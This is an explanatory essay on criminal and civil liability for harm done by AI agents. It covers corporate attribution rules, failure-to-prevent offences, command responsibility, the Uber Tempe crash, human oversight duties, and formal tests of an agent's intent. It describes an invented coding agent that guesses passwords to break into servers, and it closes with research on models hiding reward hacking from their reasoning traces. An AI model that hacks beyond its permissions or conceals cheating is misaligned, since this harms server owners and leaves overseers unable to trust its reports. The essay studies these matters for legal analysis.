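The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 first changed the rule for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes, making a company guilty if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the rule to all offences. It came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate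 criminal liability* (2026).

Good compliance procedures are no defence under either section 250 or the American rule. Section 250 is broader in one way, because the crime doesn't have to benefit the company. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a company could be guilty of a fraud in which its own manager stole from it. The firm reported in May 2026 that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the test.

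The extension matters for AI agents because hacking was not one of the listed economic crimes. If A's head of product now orders the agent to hack a rival's server, an English court can convict A as well as the manager. But a senior manager still has to commit the offence, and only an individual can be a senior manager. If B replaces its regional managers with software, fewer people's crimes could count as B's. Diamantis argued in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that automation would increasingly shield corporations from liability if the law continued to identify their misconduct with that of their employees.

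### Corporate culture in Australia

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a prosecutor prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness without finding a guilty manager. The prosecutor need only show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required obedience to the law. Culture includes the attitudes, policies and practices in the relevant part of the business. Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions.

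If A paid bonuses for meeting release dates, and its managers had told engineers not to report break-ins unless a customer complained, that would be good evidence that A tolerated the break-ins. But the Code attributes a physical act to a company only if an employee, agent or officer performed it, and a court would probably read "agent" as meaning a legal person. An Australian court could therefore find A's guilty mind in its culture and still have no criminal act to attribute to A. Parliament could fix this by adding AI systems to the list of those whose acts count as the company's.

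### Deaths caused by bad management

In 1987 a ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) uses the case to show how a manslaughter prosecution can fail when no individual employee was careless enough to be grossly negligent.

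In the UK, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed the need to show that a senior manager was individually guilty of manslaughter before convicting an organisation. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. The way senior managers organised the work must be a substantial element of the breach. The jury can also consider whether the organisation's attitudes and accepted practices encouraged the failure.

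This offence fits AI agents better than the attribution rules do, because the criminal conduct is the bad management, not the act that directly caused the death. Suppose a private hospital lets an agent set drug doses, assigns nobody to review them and ignores nurses' complaints. If the agent orders a fatal dose, a prosecutor doesn't need to find a person who chose it. The offence covers only deaths, though, so it wouldn't apply to A's break-ins unless one of them killed somebody to whom A owed a duty of care.

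### Failure to prevent fraud

Parliament took a different approach to economic crime by making it an offence for companies to fail to prevent bribery (2010), the facilitation of tax evasion (2017) and fraud (2023). Under section 199 of the 2023 Act, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits a fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The prosecution doesn't have to show that any manager knew about the fraud, but the organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

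But as Slabe notes, the prosecution must still prove that an associated *person* committed fraud. Suppose B's AI agent invents a rival bid to get a better price while negotiating a contract. If a human salesman knowingly did the same, B might have to defend its procedures in court. When the agent does it unprompted, no person has committed fraud, so B doesn't have to defend its procedures.

### Reasonable procedures for an AI agent

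If Parliament extended the offence to AI systems, the Home Office's guidance on fraud would be a useful starting point. It recommends commitment from top managers, risk assessment, proportionate controls, due diligence, training and monitoring.

For A, a risk assessment would mean testing the agent on the kinds of jobs customers give it, and repeating the tests for each new version. Its controls might include the second model that checks commands and a pause before the agent logs in to an unfamiliar machine. As part of due diligence, A would find out what permissions its customers grant, and B would ask for A's test results before using the agent. Monitoring would require somebody with the authority to suspend the agent immediately if the logs showed a break-in. Training employees is less relevant, because it wouldn't stop the agent from guessing passwords. To do that, A would have to retrain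 or restrict the model.

Elliott proposes a company's control systems as a better basis for the collective knowledge doctrine and suggests how courts could assess them. He would compare the information those systems collect with the information the company needs to obey the law. For more general crimes, he would also consider what similar firms do, how much wrongdoing got through and how easily the company could have changed the system. If B's logs record only whether a job succeeded, they don't show which machines the agent entered, so they are inadequate however carefully B's staff read them.

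Reasonable procedures will sometimes fail. A's second model prevents 90% of the break-ins, so about one still happens every two and a half years. A jury shouldn't treat a break-in as proof that A's procedures were unreasonable, because otherwise the defence could never succeed.

### The extended corporate mind

Diamantis has proposed treating an AI agent as an employee, which would let courts attribute its acts to a company. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, he addresses the company's state of mind, relying on a philosophical thesis that the mind includes any system that sufficiently assists thought. On this view, someone who keeps telephone numbers in a card index remembers them partly through the cards. Diamantis would similarly extend the corporate mind to algorithms that are integral to a company's thinking.

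The idea works well when a company relies on an algorithm's results. Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their race, and the staff follow every recommendation without examining it. The software has replaced the loan officer's judgment, so the bank shouldn't be able to claim that it had no discriminatory reason merely because no employee knew how the software reached its decisions.

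The extended mind thesis works less well for A's agent. When the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, their main example was a man with memory loss who constantly consulted and trusted his notebook. Nobody at A or B relied on the agent's choice to guess a password, and they might well have rejected it if asked. Counting every step an agent takes as its company's thought would go well beyond the original thesis. A court would also have to decide whose mind the agent extended, since A, B and customer C all have some part in the job.

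Proving the agent's state of mind is also a problem. According to Slabe, Diamantis would infer it from patterns of harmful conduct, and such patterns may be difficult to prove. A's agent enters four servers in 200,000 runs, which looks more like an occasional malfunction than a plan. The inference would be easier if the agent broke in whenever a job required a file it couldn't otherwise get.

### A crime of failing to prevent AI harm

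Slabe's own proposal, published in August 2026, avoids the question of the agent's mind altogether. It adapts the offence of failing to prevent fraud, but the prosecution would not have to prove that anybody committed a crime. It would have to prove that

1. an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and
2. the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

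The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed.

If the evidence is complete, Slabe's offence leads to much the same result for A as a negligence claim. A would probably be acquitted if it had bought the second model for $600,000 a year, and convicted if it had not. The results differ if there is no evidence because A never tested its agent. In a negligence claim, the owner of the hacked server would struggle to prove what testing would have revealed. Under Slabe's offence, A would have to prove that its precautions were adequate, which would be very difficult without test results. The offence would therefore give a company a reason to test its agent and keep the records, whereas the ordinary law of recklessness gives it a reason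 not to.

If the burden is reversed, a jury could convict A even if it thought A might well have been careful. Criminal defendants normally get the benefit of that doubt. Reversing the burden is easier to accept when the defendant is a company, which can't go to prison and has most of the evidence. British companies already face the same burden when accused of failing to prevent fraud. But convicting a company for an ordinary lapse would depart significantly from the *Model Penal Code*, which requires gross carelessness for criminal negligence.

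The offence also needs a better definition of the defendant. If a company must have both developed and deployed the system, the offence wouldn't cover B, which deployed an agent that A developed. B could connect the agent to every machine it could find and face no charge, while A would have to defend its precautions in court. Legislators would also have to decide whether to add losses together. With a $1 million threshold, a single break-in costing $500,000 would fall below it, but A's average annual total of $2 million would exceed it.

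### Who pays the fine

The New York Central's complaint about innocent stockholders applies to any corporate fine. Some of A's shareholders may have bought their shares after the break-ins, and the managers responsible may have left. *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025) criticizes corporate criminal liability for, among other failures, a breakdown in deterrence.

But shareholders do benefit when a company skimps on precautions. A saves $600,000 a year by leaving out the second model. If prosecutors convicted one in ten companies that did this, the fine would have to exceed $6 million for each year of omission to outweigh the saving, leaving aside any damages A had to pay. A smaller fine would punish the shareholders without giving A's managers a financial reason to buy the second model.

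The objection is stronger against the extended corporate mind, because if the agent's state of mind counts as A's, A can be guilty even if its managers bought every sensible safeguard. Shareholders could not then have avoided the fine by appointing better managers. Slabe's defence would spare a careful company. Slabe also points out that a conviction can lead to more than a fine. A court might order A to withdraw the model, or put A on probation and supervise its compliance programme. Those orders would also cost shareholders money, but they could directly prevent the next break-in.

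### Procedures that exist only on paper

A defence of reasonable precautions creates a different problem, because a company may pay for whatever will look good in court. Suppose B's staff read a random 1% of the year's 200,000 logs. At 15 minutes a log and $60 an hour, this costs $30,000. B could show the jury a written policy and 2,000 signed reviews. Yet if there are four break-ins that year, the chance that the sample includes any of them is only

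1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.04

Under the extended corporate mind, those signed reviews would not protect B from conviction, because its guilt would depend on what the agent did, not on B's procedures. Slabe expects few convictions and wants the offence mainly to change how the industry behaves, so it matters a great deal whether companies think impressive paperwork will protect them.

Courts could reduce this problem by asking companies to measure how well their precautions work. A can run its agent on test machines a million times each with and without the second model, and should see about two break-ins with it and 20 without. Those results would be much better evidence of due diligence than a written policy, provided the agent behaves in tests as it does when it works for customers. A bank can't test its anti-bribery training this way, because it can't repeat a year without the training to see how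 many more bribes its staff would have paid.

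## Drivers, commanders and officers who supervise

A court can hold a person liable for failing to control whoever caused the harm. The supervisor is liable for their own failure, unlike an employer who is vicariously liable. This kind of rule might apply to a manager who could have stopped the AI agent and did nothing, or to a junior employee assigned to watch the screen. Judges have applied such rules to generals, company presidents and prison officers, but have differed widely on what the supervisor must have known.

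### Commanders and their troops

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes, genocide and similar atrocities. Article 28, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, makes a military commander criminally responsible for such crimes by forces under their "effective command and control" if the commander knew or "should have known" of them. Responsibility also requires that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

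Civilian superiors are harder to convict than military commanders. According to the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A general can therefore be convicted for negligence, but a minister or company director must have been at least close to reckless.

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, stresses that command responsibility isn't strict liability and that superiors must take only the steps within their power. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, for murders, rapes and looting by his militia in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because they found that the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a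 distant commander could do about troops in a foreign country.

### Why a machine makes a poor subordinate

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city. The general knows that the weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before, but is under pressure for results and dismisses the concern. The weapon mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers.

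Although the general seems to be the kind of commander article 28 was written for, the article covers only crimes that subordinates commit, and a weapon can't commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. Coco also doubts that a weapon can be a subordinate, since controlling a tool is different from commanding people. The same gap defeats employers' liability, but it matters more here because most international crimes require a high degree of fault, so proving recklessness may not be enough to convict the general of the attack itself.

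A commander can still be liable under Article 28 if human soldiers misuse the weapon and the commander should have known. Coco sees two further problems when the weapon acts alone. First, tribunals define effective control as the "material ability" to prevent or punish crimes, and a commander may lack that ability over a system that acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Second, it is unclear how much technical understanding a commander "should" have of a system that learns new behaviour. The control problem seems less serious, because the general could have decided not to launch the weapon.

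Coco tentatively proposes three options. Lawmakers could make commanders strictly liable for any failure of an AI system, though he thinks reading existing law that way would be a stretch. They could also lower the required state of mind. A more attractive option builds on some scholars' view that command responsibility is a separate offence of neglecting a duty. A commander would then be guilty of failing to take feasible precautions, whether the danger came from soldiers or software. Coco warns that this would need significant legal development, but the UK's corporate manslaughter offence already punishes organisations for bad management in much the same way.

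### Executives with the power to prevent a violation

Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or too weak. A jury convicted Dotterweich but couldn't agree on a verdict for the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that he knew of any problem with the shipments. The Court reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out about such dangers, rather than on the public, who could not.

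John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his staff and learned that a vice president was dealing with the problem, but inspectors found rodents there again a few months later. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine in *United States v. Park* (1975). It held that responsible officers must look for violations and correct them, though they aren't required to do the impossible. If an officer produces evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he wasn't.

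This *responsible-officer doctrine* avoids most of the difficulty with machines, since it depends on the executive's power over the company and doesn't require a guilty subordinate. But it applies only to certain regulatory offences, mainly those involving food, drugs and the environment. No such offence covers an AI agent's break-ins, so a legislature would have to create one.

The defence of powerlessness would then need careful drafting. A warehouse can be kept free of rats, but A's agent will occasionally break into a server even with the second model checking its commands. A's chief executive could prevent those break-ins only by withdrawing the agent. If the power to withdraw it defeats the defence, every chief executive of an AI company is strictly liable for every remaining accident. That might be tolerable if the penalty were a $250 fine like Park's, but it is much harder to defend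 when the penalty is prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose eggs had spread salmonella. The offence would be fairer if it punished only executives who left out reasonable precautions.

### Negligent supervision and entrustment

In 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour, in southern England. The owners of a damaged yacht alleged that the officers went to bed, leaving the boys unsupervised, and that seven boys escaped and took another yacht, which hit theirs. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), the House of Lords held that the officers could owe the owners a duty of care because they controlled the boys and could foresee that escaping boys would take a boat.

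The claim concerned the officers' own carelessness. An English judge could reason similarly about an employee at B who ignored an alarm while in charge of an agent, and B would be vicariously liable for that employee. American law has a separate tort of negligent supervision, under which an employer can be liable even for acts outside the scope of employment. Many American courts, however, require the badly supervised employee to have committed a tort. If courts applied that requirement literally to AI agents, it would bring back the problem that the agent itself has committed no tort. The server's owner would therefore do better to plead ordinary negligence.

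Negligent entrustment covers people who hand something dangerous to someone they should know will misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who used it to shoot his former girlfriend. The Florida Supreme Court allowed her claim against the shop. By analogy, B might be liable if it gave the coding agent to a customer it had already caught using one to attack rivals. In the original story, customer C gave B no such warning.

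An agent can also be entrusted with something dangerous. For example, B might give it administrator passwords after seeing it guess passwords on an earlier job. Negligent entrustment is usually defined with a human recipient in mind, but a court can find B careless without using that label. Entrustment and supervision cases are still useful because they focus on what the defendant knew about the particular recipient.

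### The backup driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The federal accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), reconstructs what happened.

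The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. By then it could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

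The camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage.

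The local prosecutor's office had a prior working relationship with Uber, so a neighbouring county's prosecutor, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She wrote it in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. A prosecution of Uber might have failed, because poor oversight of operators isn't necessarily gross negligence. But the letter doesn't show whether Polk considered the decision to remove the second operator.

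Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. According to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, the authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone, but her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", and the defence replied that with a single operator in the car, a crash had been only a matter of time.

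Both arguments have force. Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing what Uber paid her to do, so she had the control that Matthias's lift operator lacked. But Uber chose how many people would watch the road, whether anyone would check on them and how much the car would do on its own to avoid a crash. The criminal case ended with the conviction of Vasquez, who had made none of those decisions.

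### A conviction for a driver on Autopilot

Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Tesla's Autopilot, a partially automated driving system, when his car left a motorway near Los Angeles in December 2019. It ran a red light at 74 mph and killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez in another car. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison but received two years' probation, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The case was believed to be the first American felony prosecution of a driver using such a system.

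In December 2023, a judge ordered Riad to pay about $23,000 in restitution. The same day, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix the system meant to keep Autopilot users attentive, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). A lawyer for one victim's family said the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it confined Autopilot to motorways. One victim's widow blamed both Riad and Tesla, according to Carrier Management (2023). Only Riad was a defendant in the criminal case, but civil courts can act on her view by dividing the damages, as a Florida jury later did over another Autopilot crash.

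### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system often protects the system in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank, so the operators relied on misleading readings, concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points to the designers of the control room and to managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

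Vasquez fits this description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their jobs. But her inattention was also predictable. The NTSB reviewed decades of research on *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People get worse at detecting failures as failures get rarer. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which the NTSB cites, people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it varied. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, so its operators had little reason to expect a disaster on any particular trip.

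A company that appoints a human supervisor may therefore reduce its own risk of blame more than it reduces the risk of harm. The law can discourage this by assessing whether an ordinary attentive person could do the job for a whole shift. In Vasquez's job, such a person might be able to stay off the phone but unable to stay as alert in the third hour as in the first.

### How people divide the blame

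Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) tested whether the public would also blame the human more. In five studies, American participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian and rated each driver's responsibility from 0 to 100. In the main cases, a human and a machine shared the driving, with one in charge and the other meant to correct mistakes.

When only the backup driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether it was the human or the machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was the main driver or the backup.

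| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short scenarios | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short scenarios, different comparison cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between killing one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Mock articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was present. In the second study, they gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame, but only 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching it. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when the human and the machine both err, and that national safety rules may be needed instead.

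The last row of the table weakens this conclusion. That study had the largest and most representative sample, but the difference was only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, which is unlikely to decide many verdicts. The participants also weren't told what the carmaker knew about inattentive drivers, which a real jury would probably hear. The experiments better support the narrower claim that a company looks less blameworthy when a human is beside its machine.

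### The UK's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a *user-in-charge* is someone who sits in an authorised vehicle, in a position to control it, while it drives itself. That person does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, but is still responsible for a driver's other duties and must not be drunk.

The vehicle can issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over within a set time. If the user doesn't, the immunity ends when that time runs out, unless the offence results from the vehicle's failure to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a vehicle left badly parked when the user gets out, and it doesn't protect a user who tampers with the equipment to make the vehicle drive itself where it shouldn't. A defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were a user-in-charge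 and that the time to take over had not run out.

Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. Ministers must set rules to ensure that users can perceive a transition demand and have enough time to respond, and that the vehicle drives safely in the meantime. The law firm Shoosmiths explains that when nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

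The immunity in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* wouldn't have helped Vasquez or Riad. Under the Act, a vehicle drives "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention", and both were supposed to be monitoring theirs that way. The Act therefore separates drivers who must watch the road from those who needn't, and relies on the government to authorise vehicles for the second group only if they can drive safely without a human monitor. The Act is mostly a framework, and as of 31 May 2026 the part on authorising vehicles was not in force, so nobody could yet qualify as a user-in-charge.

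Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, compared the British plans with models from France and Singapore before Parliament passed the Act. They regard permanent human oversight as a "crude fix" that conflicts with what psychologists know about attention and often cancels the benefit of automation. They would require experiments to show that people can take over in the time a transition demand allows. Such tests matter because a passenger can face prosecution once that time runs out.

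The Act also leaves a gap, because if an authorised car kills someone, the user is immune and the entity may lose its authorisation without being guilty of any crime. According to the law firm Ashfords, criminal liability can arise where false safety information leads to death or serious injury. A company that told the regulator the truth about a flawed car would not commit that offence, which gives companies a reason to disclose problems.

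### The EU's duties of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure. Under article 14, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Under article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

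These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent like A's usually wouldn't be high-risk.

The Act imposes its fines for breaking these duties on providers and deployers, not on the supervising employee, which reduces the danger of a moral crumple zone. But article 14 requires only "appropriate and proportionate" oversight. It doesn't set how many systems one person may oversee or how often that person must catch a failure. The only number it sets is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features: two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

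### One supervisor and 400 agents

Suppose B runs 400 agents at once, each completing two jobs a day. Over 250 working days, that makes 200,000 runs, as in the invented case, where there were four break-ins. If every agent acts once every ten seconds, a single supervisor would have to follow 40 actions a second. B can't expect anyone to do that, so the supervisor has to rely on alarms.

An alarm that sounds after the agent has entered a server is nearly useless, because the agent may have copied the files before anyone reads the message. The agent must stop and wait for a reply before it logs in to an unfamiliar machine, and stay stopped if nobody answers. The British rules on transition demands have a similar aim for cars, but an agent can stop much more easily than a car on a motorway.

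Now suppose the alarm catches 90% of the break-ins and also stops 1% of the harmless runs. It would go off about eight times a day, which leaves the supervisor an hour for each alarm. The numbers are still discouraging:

2,000 false alarms ÷ 3.6 real ones ≈ 555

The supervisor would see about 555 harmless requests for every dangerous one, and a dangerous one only about every 14 weeks, which are conditions in which people stop looking. If the supervisor noticed only a third of the real break-ins, the same detection rate as participants in the 1993 experiment had with steady automation, about 2.8 of the four would still happen each year.

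B could counter this by planting fake break-ins among the alarms. Airport security staff already see fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens for the same reason. If one alarm in 20 were a test, the supervisor would see one every two or three days, and B would learn how many the supervisor caught. A court could then compare the supervisor's record on the tests with the one mistake that led to the lawsuit.

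Who should answer for that mistake depends on how B had set up the job. A supervisor who watched television and approved every request unread would be in much the same position as Vasquez. A supervisor who had to clear 500 alarms a day, or who had no authority to stop a paying customer's job, could fairly claim to have been powerless, which Park could not. The manager who decided how many agents each person oversaw would find that claim much harder to make.

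## Whether a model can itself intend or be reckless

The doctrines discussed so far concern the fault of people and organisations, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and can't commit a crime or a tort. Yet an agent that guesses passwords until it gets into a server looks as if it is trying to get in. Some of its internal states may function as intentions do in a person. A court could still ignore those states, or treat them as evidence about the people behind the agent without holding the agent itself liable.

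Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains why such evidence could be useful. A manager who knowingly helps a human hacker can be an accomplice, but one who gives the same help to an AI agent that chooses to hack by itself cannot, because there is no crime to be an accomplice to. Ashton doesn't think an algorithm's intention would automatically count as its owner's, but a clear test for that intention would make it harder for the owner to deny knowing what the algorithm was going to do.

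### A definition that a machine could meet

English judges avoid defining intention and leave it to the jury's good sense, but computer scientists need a more exact definition. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone who does an act intends an outcome if they would not have done the act had it made no difference to that outcome.

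Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined this. Suppose an agent does *a* when it could have done *a′*. It intended the outcome O if *a′* would have been at least as good for it, provided that O was going to happen anyway. Leaving aside a refinement for chance events, the condition is

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

where U is expected utility, the average score of the results measured by the agent's own aims. If the agent had several reasons, O can be a set of outcomes, but the set mustn't include anything that the test could do without.

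In an earlier example, customer C's job needed a code library, and the agent guessed the password to a stranger's server and copied the library. Suppose that finishing the job scores 10 points, guessing the password loses 1 point and giving up scores 0, so breaking in to finish the job scores 9. The agent intended anything that would have raised the score for giving up to at least 9.

| What happens anyway | Score for giving up | Intended? |
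|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the library | 10 | Yes |
| Somebody else opens the server, and the library follows | 10 | Yes |
| The server crashes | 0 | No |

The agent intended to enter the server because that was its means of getting the library. English law also treats means as intended. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court still found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

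The lack of the owner's permission also fails the test, since the agent would have been just as well off with permission. The same is true of most burglars, and criminal law handles this through what they *knew* about permission. The formula could therefore show that an agent intended to get into a server without showing that it had registered the server as off limits.

The result also depends on how someone describes the events. Halpern discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. A bystander who diverts it intends only to hit the man if the model of the situation treats the hit and his death as separate events, but intends his death if the model treats them as one. Lawyers for company A and the server's owner would probably argue about whether to separate events in this way.

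Law and ordinary speech differ on whether someone who tries to bring about an unlikely outcome intends it. Halpern thinks it odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, because we would normally say they hope to. Ashton illustrates the legal position with an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but who intended to hit his target if he does hit it. On the legal view, an agent that tries a single password with little chance of success would likewise intend to get in.

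### Side effects that the agent foresees

The server's crash doesn't fit the formula, but a court might still count it as intended. English lawyers say that a defendant obliquely intends a side effect that he knows is virtually certain. This roughly matches knowledge under the *Model Penal Code*. Wilma, who blew up an airliner to kill two of its hundred passengers, had that knowledge about the other 98 deaths.

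Ashton expects algorithms to do more harm as a side effect of pursuing a target than by aiming at harm, because they are single-minded and lack common sense. The Law Commission's 1993 wording of intent would cover a result that the defendant knows will occur in the ordinary course of events if he achieves his purpose. Ashton also reports a further requirement from the legal writer Smith that would exempt anyone whose purpose is to avoid the result, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house to save its life, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury.

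So if A's agent predicted that its login would crash the server, the crash would be obliquely intended. A court wouldn't have to work out the agent's real aim, which Ashton regards as a practical advantage. But some systems choose actions without explicitly predicting their results, so there may be no prediction to find. Under a legal test based on foresight, a developer could even benefit from building an agent that never predicts the damage it might do.

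### Testing what a system was after

Nobody can read a utility score directly off a language model, so Ward and colleagues offer a second version of their definition that relies only on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees that the outcome will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently.

They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin always placed at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them.

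Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4. A user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get the user medical help.

Another trial shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

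An investigator could run a similar experiment on A's agent by restoring the job to the moment before the break-in and supplying the library. If the agent broke in on 40 of 100 restarts without the library and on none with it, that would be good evidence that it broke in to get the library, as long as supplying the library hadn't also alerted it that somebody was watching.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

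Ashton quotes a trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Investigators can examine the inner workings of an algorithm, at least in principle. With a language model, the most readable evidence is often its reasoning trace, the reasoning steps it writes out before it answers or acts.

Suppose the trace includes a statement that the server belongs to a stranger but that the default password may still work. This statement would help supply what the formula left out, because it shows that the model had registered the lack of permission. It also becomes part of the input for the model's next step, so it may have affected what the model did.

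A trace can also omit what influenced the model's output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was presented as the product of unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could cheat. It learned to cheat in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six kinds of task it mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

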